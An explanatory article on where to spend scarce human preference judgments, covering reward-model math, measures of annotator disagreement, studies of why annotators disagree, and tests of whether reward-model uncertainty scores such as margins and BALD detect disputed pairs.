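# Directing limited human feedback to the items people disagree about

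## What does it mean to aim human feedback at disputed items?

Human feedback is people's judgments of an AI model's outputs, such as which of two answers is better or whether a reply is harmful. Developers use these judgments to train and test language models. The people they pay or ask to make the judgments are called annotators. Annotators cost money, and a language model can produce far more text than they could read, so someone has to choose which outputs they will judge. The simplest method is to choose at random. An alternative is to try to predict which items people will disagree about and collect judgments on those.

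Whether it makes sense to aim human feedback at disputed items depends a good deal on how the judgments will be used once annotators have given them.

### From a judgment to a training signal

The usual unit of human feedback is the preference pair, which consists of one prompt (the text a user sends to the model) and two candidate answers, A and B. An annotator says which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, points out that comparisons are popular because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A comparison shows only that the annotator judged one answer better than the other, and both may be false. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that an annotator may favor a wrong answer because it sounds confident.

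People cannot sit beside the model and score every answer it tries out in training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Its training usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a hidden strength and that its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e^r gives

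P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Only the gap between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. For each pair, training tries to lower the quantity −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), known as the loss. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model already scored the chosen answer one point higher, and 1.31 if it scored that answer one point lower. The developer then trains the language model itself towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

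Disagreement among annotators affects the training loss. Suppose five annotators judge the same pair of answers and three choose A. If all five votes go into the training data, the loss is lowest when the reward model predicts a 0.6 probability that A is preferred, which corresponds to a gap of log(3/2), or about 0.41, between the two answers' scores. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the pair is recorded as a win for A, just as a unanimous pair would be, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Even with all five votes in the data, a gap near zero can mean either that everybody finds the answers about equally good or that two camps hold strong and opposite views.

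### Why developers ration judgments

The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project (2025), which built a family of reward models, reports that fewer than 20 trained annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per preference pair. Commercial prices are higher. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, compared with less than a cent for one from an AI judge, a language model that compares the answers in a person's place. Buyers also have to book annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead, and they should expect to discard much of the early batches.

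In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models on human or synthetic (machine-made) preference data, spending the same amount on each. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30 and a synthetic one cost one to two cents. At every budget where they tried both, up to $1,000, the synthetic data did as well or better. Human data on helpfulness overtook the best synthetic result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarization it never did. A language model judged the answers, which might favour data labelled by another language model, though it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other. Taken at face value, the result is evidence against buying human judgments in bulk for ordinary items. It doesn't settle whether a smaller, well-chosen set would be worth the price.

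The idea of choosing what to label predates language models. In 1994, Lewis and Gale's *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* described a method for sorting newswire stories in which people label a few, a classifier is fitted to those labels, and people then label the stories whose category is least clear to it, with the cycle repeating. They called this uncertainty sampling, and it cut the labelling needed for a given level of performance by as much as 500-fold. The general practice of letting an algorithm choose what people label next is called active learning. Christiano and colleagues applied it to comparisons when they set out RLHF in 2017. They kept several reward predictors and sent people the pairs on which the predictors differed most, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts. An early attempt by Gleave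 and Irving to use active learning with language models found no benefit over random choice. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) attributed this partly to redundancy, since a batch of the most uncertain pairs can be full of near-repeats. Their method also selects for variety among the prompts. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) matched answers as in a Swiss chess tournament to get more out of a limited labelling budget.

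These methods are all designed to find what the model has not yet learned, so finding disagreement among people requires a different measure.

### Measuring disagreement

Human disagreement is the spread of judgments that different people give to the same item. When a share p of people answer yes to a yes/no question, one measure of disagreement is the variance, p(1 − p), which Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Another is the entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 1 bit at an even split. With five annotators, the possible splits give the following values.

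| Votes | p | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Score gap that best fits the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | no upper limit |
| 4/1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
| 3/2 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.41 |

Variance and entropy rank yes/no items in the same order, so a developer can use either to pick out the most disputed ones. They differ in how much weight they give a lone dissenter. A 4/1 split scores two thirds as high as a 3/2 split by variance and about three quarters as high by entropy, so the choice matters when a developer averages the scores. Entropy also works directly for questions with more than two possible answers.

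Neither measure records which answer the majority gave. Ni and colleagues give the example of an item to which 20% of people say yes while a model predicts 80%. The predicted variance matches the observed variance even though the model has the wrong majority. A model that made this mistake on every item would show no error if judged by variance alone, so they also compare the predicted share of yes answers with the observed share.

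Small panels can also miss disagreement. If one person in five in the population would dissent, five annotators drawn at random will still all side with the majority about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so a 5/0 vote is rather weak evidence of consensus. A split vote is also imperfect evidence of dispute, because some recorded answers don't reflect a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ni and colleagues note that repeated judgments may be missing for most tasks, including preferences between chatbot answers. When each item has only one vote, a developer who wants to direct feedback to disputed items has to predict which items people would disagree about.

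### Disagreement, doubt and error

People disagree about an item when they judge it differently. A model is unsure when it assigns nearly even probabilities to the possible answers, and wrong when its answer fails a standard someone has chosen. These are easy to confuse, especially with reward models, because the same prediction can reflect either disagreement among people or the model's lack of data. A prediction of 0.6 may mean that the model has learned from many votes that three in five people prefer A, or that it has seen no similar pairs and is close to guessing. Statisticians use "aleatoric uncertainty" for the spread that remains however much data one collects, and "epistemic uncertainty" for the ignorance that more data would remove.

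Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, counted how often human disagreement, model uncertainty and model error occur separately. They ran eight image classifiers on two sets of pictures that several people had labelled, and treated disagreement among the classifiers as one sign of uncertainty. One set had 3,572 faces, and up to ten people had named the emotion in each. People were divided and the classifiers unanimous on 1,195 faces, while the classifiers were divided and people unanimous on 186. Most of the classifiers missed the human majority's answer on only 103 of the 1,195 faces that divided people alone. They missed it on 497 of the 1,376 faces that divided both people and classifiers, or more than a third.

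The other set, 10,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, gives a more dramatic figure that deserves less weight. People were divided and the classifiers unanimous on 5,044 pictures, and most classifiers were wrong on only eight of these. But about 50 people labelled each picture, and Singh and Pakrashi count a picture as divided if even one of them dissents, so a single accidental click can make a picture count as divided.

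Error and disagreement are more closely linked in text. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had three native speakers of the relevant dialect judge whether each of 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments was sexist. The specially trained classifiers and the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30–45% of the contested comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. Some of that difference comes from the scoring, because a model that sides with the one dissenter counts as wrong. Contested comments made up only 25–34% of the test sets, so at these rates at least roughly a third of all the mistakes were on comments the annotators agreed about.

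### What the judgments are for

Developers often want to train a model to one standard. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the company's written rules for its models as a shared framework for training and evaluation. Under written rules, a 3/2 split usually means that somebody misapplied a rule or that the rule is unclear. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe disagreement as noise when the task has a single true answer, such as how many times a name occurs in a document. Ten more votes from the same crowd would then be a poor use of limited feedback, because one ruling from a person who knows the rules would be enough.

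That ruling would be nearly useless to someone who wants to learn the full range of opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn, and argues that anyone who claims success must say whose preferences define it. Learning the range of opinion takes many different people per item. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) has over 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries, who earned $28 to $90 an hour. It includes fixed prompts meant to show how opinions on the same prompt vary.

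In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people what a good answer should do or avoid on prompts where values matter. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full record includes a demand to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another to include the Islamic context that explains the practice. The distilled version keeps only highly rated criteria that are compatible with one another, and it contains neither demand. Someone studying the range of opinion would want to keep that conflict, while someone who needs one coherent standard has to remove it.

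Feedback can also help decide what the standard should be. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on which the ideal behaviour is arguable. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied OpenAI's written rules. The two agreed about 80% of the time, with the gaps clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI changed the rules in response to some of these gaps. It concentrated on cases where the public shared a preference that differed from the rules, and left divisions within the crowd for later. If all five annotators of an item reject what the rules prescribe, their votes have zero variance and zero entropy, so a method that looks for split votes would miss the item, even though it is about the best one could find for revising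 the rules.

Last, a developer may want to estimate how often something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI also tests its models on conversations chosen for their difficulty, and warns that the error rates on these do not represent ordinary traffic. Results also depend on who does the rating, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

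Disputed items distort such an estimate in the same way as difficult ones. Suppose a model fails on 40% of disputed items and 10% of the rest, and disputed items make up 5% of traffic. The true failure rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%, but a reviewer who looks only at disputed items will report 40%. If the reviewer also sampled some undisputed items and knows how likely each item was to be selected, they can correct the estimate by reweighting. If undisputed items had no chance of selection, the sample contains no information about how the model did on the other 95% of its traffic.

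## How often do people disagree about AI answers, and why?

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a paper on preferences in text and audio, cites earlier research in which pairs of annotators agreed 73–77% of the time on summaries and 63% of the time on helpful and harmless answers. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. The rates come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. They also don't show what the disagreements are about. Finding that out requires datasets that keep every annotator's vote.

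### MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two such datasets and published the individual votes, which had been public only in aggregated form. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators compared the answers in each pair, chose one or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Annotators scored each answer separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and two more people joined the first three when the scores were more than two points apart (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtracting one answer's score from the other's. They counted a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

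Preferences on a pair of answers diverge if the annotators disagree about which answer is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. Two slight votes for A and two slight votes for B would not qualify. By this definition, preferences diverge on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Under a stricter test, which requires significant preferences on both sides, HelpSteer2 has the higher rate, at 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref.

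The gap between the datasets may not mean much, because they label preferences differently. MultiPref's annotators marked their preferences as significant themselves, while HelpSteer2's labels are calculated by subtracting one response's score from the other's. Panel size also affects how often annotators disagree. If one person in five would dissent on a given pair, a panel of four will split 59% of the time and a panel of three 48%.

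Zhang and colleagues also report quadratic weighted kappa, a standard agreement score for graded judgments:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement observed) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance if annotators kept their usual mix of answers but gave them without regard to the item. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared disagreement was 73% and 61% of what chance would produce. That is a lot of disagreement for data that developers use as a training target.

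Experts also disagree with each other often. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair, and Jha (2026) calculates in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Panels this small would produce a similar rate even if both groups had the same preferences, though Jha treats it as a difference between them. If 80% of all annotators, expert or not, prefer A, two panels of two that each agree internally will still choose opposite winners 11% of the time.

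### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they would assign the same causes, and their agreement (kappa) was just under 0.6 on both. A pair can have more than one cause, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

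| Cause | What differs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | Reading of an ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Notice or weight given to mistakes | 14% | 24% |
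| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to refuse | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one MultiPref prompt, someone asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is 356 words long and includes a numbered list of factors to consider, while the other is 53 words. In a HelpSteer2 prompt, someone tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program). One answer is a speech in character about being robust and scalable, while the other shows a command prompt ready for input. Both are fair readings of the request. In a third prompt, someone asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea outright, and the other starts to list methods.

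Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and perspective rather than annotator error. They estimate that over 75% of disagreements are influenced by factors such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, but the rest of the ranking is less certain. Format comes second in HelpSteer2, while in MultiPref it ties with underspecified prompts and pairs of refusals. The samples are also small: a share of 20% in 100 pairs has a margin of error of about eight points either way. The absence of safety disputes from HelpSteer2 is probably due in large part to its prompts, over 95% of which come from a site where people share their ordinary ChatGPT conversations. MultiPref also draws on Anthropic's harmlessness data.

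Even so, the table shows a problem with sending human feedback wherever people disagree. A 2/2 vote on the length of advice about a necklace has the same variance and entropy as a 2/2 vote on hitting a pet. If a developer bought more votes on 100 diverging pairs like those in HelpSteer2, about 44 would involve length and perhaps none would involve safety. That might suit a developer choosing a default answer length, but one worried about harm would mostly be paying for opinions on style. The quarter of pairs that involve errors need a fact-check rather than more votes.

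A score that reflects how far apart the verdicts are may work better. Zhang and colleagues ranked the prompts in another test set by the predicted chance that an answer would receive both the lowest and the highest rating. Of the 50 top-ranked prompts, 42% involved a choice between complying and refusing.

### The item, the annotator and the task

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested whether disagreement comes from the item itself by having the same people judge the same answers in two ways. The study used 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and recruited 33 computer science students. In one round, the students rated each answer alone from 1 to 5. In the other, at a different time and in a different order, they chose the better of the two answers and said how much better it was.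 Two students judged each item.

Agreement was similar in the two rounds, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, which is some evidence against the common belief that comparisons give cleaner data. But the students disagreed on largely different items in the two rounds. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students were at least three points apart, which happened on about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between the two ambiguous sets was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), compared with about 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance. Even for the same student, the preference implied by their ratings matched the one they stated directly on only 60% of items, although most of the mismatches involved a tie in one of the rounds.

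Dsouza and Kovatchev's data don't establish their inference that difficulty depends more on how the task is set up than on the item. A harsh student and a lenient one can differ by three points on both answers and still agree about which is better, so ratings and comparisons partly measure different kinds of disagreement. Only two students judged each item, so one student changing their mind can also move an item into or out of the ambiguous set. Still, a developer who finds disputed answers by collecting ratings shouldn't assume that comparisons will divide people on the same items.

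Their test of the annotator as a source of disagreement is weaker, because it compared the students with small language models (at most 8 billion parameters). The items that divided these models hardly overlapped with those that divided the students (below 0.07), but this finding has not held up for newer models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports on texts that three people had each sorted into categories. Where two of them disagreed, language models matched the third person much less often and also disagreed more with one another. Some texts, then, are hard for nearly everyone. But that task was to apply written categories, and people may divide differently when asked which answer they like.

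*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) provides better evidence about individual annotators. Seven people compared model-written texts on several qualities and overall. Two relied mostly on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave weight to almost every quality. For six of the seven, overall choices closely matched choices on one quality (kappa 0.47–0.83), which would not happen if they were answering at random. The readers seem to have different priorities, but this could also be partly a halo effect, since a reader who has already picked a favourite may rate it higher on every quality.

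### A hundred opinions on one conversation

Panels of two to five people can show that a dispute exists but not how large it is. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) instead asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to 16 questions about each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. An expert also labelled each conversation. The researchers aimed for equal numbers across age and racial groups. They removed 19 people for poor work, leaving 104.

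The standard error on an evenly split question is about 5 percentage points with 104 votes but 22 with five, so a 3/2 result is compatible with almost anything from near consensus to an even split. Collecting so many votes per conversation limits how many conversations can be rated. The 36,400 sets of ratings in DICES would have been enough to put four annotators on each of 9,100 conversations. The levels of disagreement in DICES also don't carry over to ordinary use, because the conversations come from people who were trying to cause trouble.

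Even with this many votes, the choice of measure affects which group appears to agree most. On a standard reliability statistic, Latine annotators agreed with one another significantly more than other racial groups did. White annotators agreed most when the researchers measured the share of each group that picked its most popular answer.

### Telling carelessness from real difference

Aroyo and colleagues removed annotators who had worked suspiciously fast or had given every conversation the same label. These checks exclude people who aren't trying, but they can also exclude honest people with an unusually high or low threshold for calling something unsafe.

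HelpSteer2 filtered its annotations much more heavily. Agreement on helpfulness started at a kappa of 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the instructions, kept only the three closest of up to five scores, and dropped annotators whom the contractor distrusted or who consistently disagreed with others. They then removed the roughly 10% of samples on which scores still differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.791. In total, they discarded about half of all annotations. Clearer instructions may well have helped, but deleting disagreement raises agreement whatever the reason people disagreed. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the differences reflected genuine preferences. They wanted clean training data, and their reward models scored well on a standard benchmark. But the discarded annotations would be the ones of interest to someone looking for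 items people disagree about.

High agreement can be a bad sign. Kraus and Kroll retell how UCLA researchers defined television violence so tightly that their annotators agreed very well, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

Asking the same person again is a more direct check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between two answers to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their original preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight, but the sample is so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

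If that 68% holds more widely, much of what looks like disagreement between people could be each person's own inconsistency. Suppose everyone has a settled preference but reports the wrong one with probability e. A person then matches their own earlier answer with probability (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.68 when e = 0.2. Two people with identical preferences would also match only 68% of the time, slightly more than the 63% that researchers have found between different annotators on helpful and harmless answers. A study of ten participants on one unusual task can't establish this, and a person who changes their mind in three days hasn't necessarily been careless. But without repeat ratings, which most preference datasets lack, researchers can't rule it out.

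People can be much more consistent when the question is simpler. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again later with the order reversed, no rating changed by more than one point. The researchers also included pairs of identical answers, which received the maximum rating 46 out of 48 times.

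Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *DramaGrow* (2026), five annotators compared model-written drama and gave a confidence level, one main reason and a supporting quotation for each preference. In a later round of 135 pairs, a supermajority agreed on 114 and the panel was divided on 21. With reasons like these, a developer could set aside the splits over length and keep the rest. However, collecting reasons adds to the cost, and Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that people often can't say accurately how they reached a decision, so an annotator may have made up the explanation afterwards.

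Reliability models try to sort the votes by statistics alone. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each pair has a hidden true verdict t: A is better, B is better, or they tie. Each annotator j has a table of probabilities C_j(t, k), the chance that they answer k when the truth is t. Given everyone's votes y_j on a pair,

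P(truth is t | votes) ∝ π_t × ∏_j C_j(t, y_j),

where π_t is how common verdict t is overall. The fitting procedure estimates the truth for every pair, then updates each annotator's table by counting how often their answers matched those estimates, and repeats until the numbers settle. An annotator's reliability is their average chance of giving the true verdict.

The model assumes that each pair has a single hidden true verdict, which is a problem when annotators have different tastes. If each pair contains a long and a short answer, and seven of ten annotators always choose the long one while three always choose the short one, a model that starts from the majority's choices would conclude that the long answer is truly better every time. It would give the three dissenters the lowest possible reliability score, below that of someone who tossed a coin. Huang and colleagues say they don't mean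 the hidden verdict as an objectively correct answer, but the calculation treats it as one. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model that allows for systematic disagreement between subpopulations as well as differences in competence, and it recovers the right labels better than traditional methods when groups differ. This helps if the disagreement follows groups that the developer knows about, but a preference for short answers probably doesn't.

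Oesterling and colleagues looked for patterns in what each person objects to. They listed concepts that might appear in a DICES conversation, such as the user asking for advice or the chatbot changing the subject. They then fitted short rules of the form "unsafe if X and Y are present" to each annotator's labels. In earlier tests on labels from language models, similar rules had reproduced 71–83% of the judgments. The team then compared each person's rules with rules fitted to the expert labels.

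Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was fine. Oesterling and colleagues class this as a misunderstanding of the task. Repeat ratings would never reveal it, because these annotators make the same judgment every time. It isn't clear that they were at fault. Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether the *conversation* contains harmful content, while the screen highlighted only the last turn as the part to assess.

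Other annotators marked replies unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of correcting the user. Oesterling and colleagues attribute this to an ambiguous policy, since nothing told annotators whether changing the subject was good enough. They also give an example of a difference in values between generations, but it involves much the same dispute. A user insists that the Earth is flat and ringed by a wall of ice, and the chatbot responds kindly and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues concede that the line between ambiguous policy and differing values is often blurry. A developer could eliminate most of the split votes by writing a rule about changing the subject, but would have to side with one of the groups.

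## Does a model's own uncertainty show where people disagree?

Most preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so a developer can't look up which pairs divide people. A reward model gives a probability for every pair it scores, but with ordinary reward models, a probability near 0.5 doesn't indicate that people would split. When researchers tested this signal on pairs with several votes each, it separated divided pairs from agreed ones no better than guessing. Reward models trained to predict the spread of judgments do better, though still not well.

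### Four scores for uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling needs a measure of how unsure the model is about each item. The simplest is the entropy of its prediction, H(p), where p is the model's probability that people prefer answer A. Human disagreement can be measured with the same formula, using the share of annotators who chose A as p. The two entropies are easy to confuse, but they are sure to match only if the model has learned the vote shares.

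A second score is the margin, |r_A − r_B|, where a small margin means high uncertainty. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, the predicted probability that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their rewards, so sorting pairs by smallest margin or by highest entropy gives the same order.

Neither score can show whether a prediction of 0.5 comes from knowledge or from ignorance. For that, developers train an ensemble, a set of models that differ in their random starting points or in the data they saw. Training a large language model several times over is expensive, so Melo and colleagues keep one language model fixed and train several small networks on top of it. The third score is the spread of the members' rewards. If K members give an answer the scores r₁ to r_K, with average r̄, the spread is the standard deviation

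u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, turns this spread into an interval around each score, r̄ ± βu, where β sets the width. The model counts as unsure about a pair if the two answers' intervals overlap. However, adding a constant to all of one member's scores can change the spread without changing any of that member's predictions. If one member scores two answers 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, they agree about the pair, yet the standard deviation for each answer is about 7. A training penalty that keeps every member's scores centred on zero prevents this.

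The fourth score is BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It works with probabilities, so constants don't affect it:

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k),

where p_k is member k's probability and p̄ is the average over members. The first term is the uncertainty of the ensemble as a whole, and the second is how unsure the members are individually. The difference is large when the members are each confident but contradict one another, which suggests that a new label would teach the model something. The "disagreement" in the name is among the members and has nothing to do with people.

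### Two disputed items and one settled one

Suppose a developer has an ensemble of two models and is considering three pairs, A, B and C. People are evenly split on A and C, while 95% agree about B.

| Item | People's votes | Members' predictions | Average prediction | Human entropy (bits) | Model entropy (bits) | BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
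| B | 95/5 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.71 |
| C | 50/50 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |

Entropy sampling ranks A and B equally and C last. If the budget covers votes on only two items, they will be A and B, although people disagree about A and C.

Entropy sampling isn't a very good choice for training either. One way to measure how much the model has left to learn about an item is to take its loss on people's votes and subtract the lowest loss any prediction could achieve. The difference is 0 bits for A, 0.71 for B and 1.20 for C. Yet half of the budget goes to A, where the prediction is already right, and none to C, where it is furthest off. This may be one reason entropy sampling sometimes does worse than choosing at random.

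BALD fixes the problem with A. Items A and B have the same average prediction, but both ensemble members predict an even split on A, so its BALD score is 1 − 1 = 0. Their predictions on B contradict each other, so its score is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. This is sensible if the aim is to teach the model, but it gives a low score to any dispute the ensemble has already learned to predict. Item C also scores 0, because both members make the same mistake. A developer who used BALD to look for disagreement among people would therefore pick B, the only item on which people nearly all agree.

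The term that BALD subtracts, the members' average entropy, is more promising. It is 1 bit for A and 0.29 bits for B, the same as the human entropy, and it is the standard estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. *RewardUQ* explains that under the usual Bradley-Terry assumptions, each answer has one fixed reward and all the variation in people's choices is random noise around it. The spread of an ensemble's rewards is then supposed to measure only what the model hasn't learned, so the average entropy has to measure the variation in people's choices. But item C shows that it does so only if the members' probabilities are close to the real vote shares.

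Checking a model's calibration won't establish whether its uncertainty shows where people disagree. A model is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it gives a probability of 0.7, the predicted answer wins 70% of the time. If annotators unanimously prefer the first answer in seven pairs and the second in three, a model that predicts 0.7 for the first answer every time is perfectly calibrated, even though the annotators never disagree. The reward models in *RewardUQ* were fairly well calibrated on a benchmark with one verdict per pair, but a developer needs several votes per pair to find out whether 0.7 means that three people in ten would dissent.

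Singh and Pakrashi had those votes for their faces and their small pictures of animals and vehicles. They calculated the rank correlation between each classifier's entropy and the entropy of the human votes. This correlation is 1 when two scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the eight classifiers, it was 0.24–0.35 for the small pictures and 0.42–0.55 for the faces. Averaging the classifiers' entropies gave 0.36 for the small pictures and 0.57 for the faces. Disagreement among the classifiers' chosen labels had a lower correlation than this average, at 0.32 and 0.42. That fits the reasoning about BALD, although this measure is coarse because it is zero whenever all eight choose the same label.

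Confidence thresholds didn't help much. The classifiers' average confidence was above 0.95 on 49% of the faces, and human disagreement on these was still about 63% of its level across all faces. Singh and Pakrashi note that the link between model uncertainty and human disagreement was stronger for faces, where the training labels were majority votes, than for the small pictures, where they were single labels. The faces were also much harder and more disputed, so it isn't clear that the labels caused the difference.

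Something similar seems to happen with text. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports that language models' uncertainty doesn't fully match human uncertainty. The two were more closely related in datasets where the models rarely chose a label that no annotator had chosen.

### Ordinary reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues ran the corresponding test for preferences, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model from 2024, and kept 500 pairs from each dataset for testing. They trained some models with the Bradley-Terry loss and others, on HelpSteer2 only, to predict each answer's helpfulness score. They trained each kind twice, once on aggregated labels and once on every individual annotation. They also tested two much larger reward models, one from Skywork with 27 billion parameters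 and Nvidia's Nemotron with 70 billion, but only on MultiPref, because both had been trained on parts of HelpSteer2.

The margin did not reflect disagreement, because it wasn't small on divided pairs. The model that predicted helpfulness from aggregated scores put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 points apart when most of them saw a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs and 1.34 on pairs with significant preferences on both sides, where the dispute is sharpest.

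Zhang and colleagues then used the margin to detect these sharply divided pairs. They measured its AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random divided pair above a random other pair, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The last three rows of the table are for models that predict a spread.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, aggregated labels | 0.46 | 0.48 |
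| Bradley-Terry, all annotations | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness score, aggregated labels | – | 0.49 |
| Helpfulness score, all annotations | – | 0.48 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.49 | – |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.40 | – |
| Mean and variance, wins and losses only | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, graded votes | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Distribution of ratings | – | 0.65 |

All the ordinary models scored below 0.5. With 500 test pairs, of which perhaps 11–15% are sharply divided, chance could move a score by about 0.08 either way, so most of these scores are consistent with guessing. Nemotron's 0.40 is probably worse than guessing, which means a developer who sent people the pairs with the smallest Nemotron margins would find fewer sharp disputes than by picking pairs at random.

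One likely reason is that a small margin is a better sign of a tie than of disagreement. The ordinary models gave smaller margins to pairs that most annotators called ties, and collecting more votes on those pairs would mostly confirm that the answers are about equally good.

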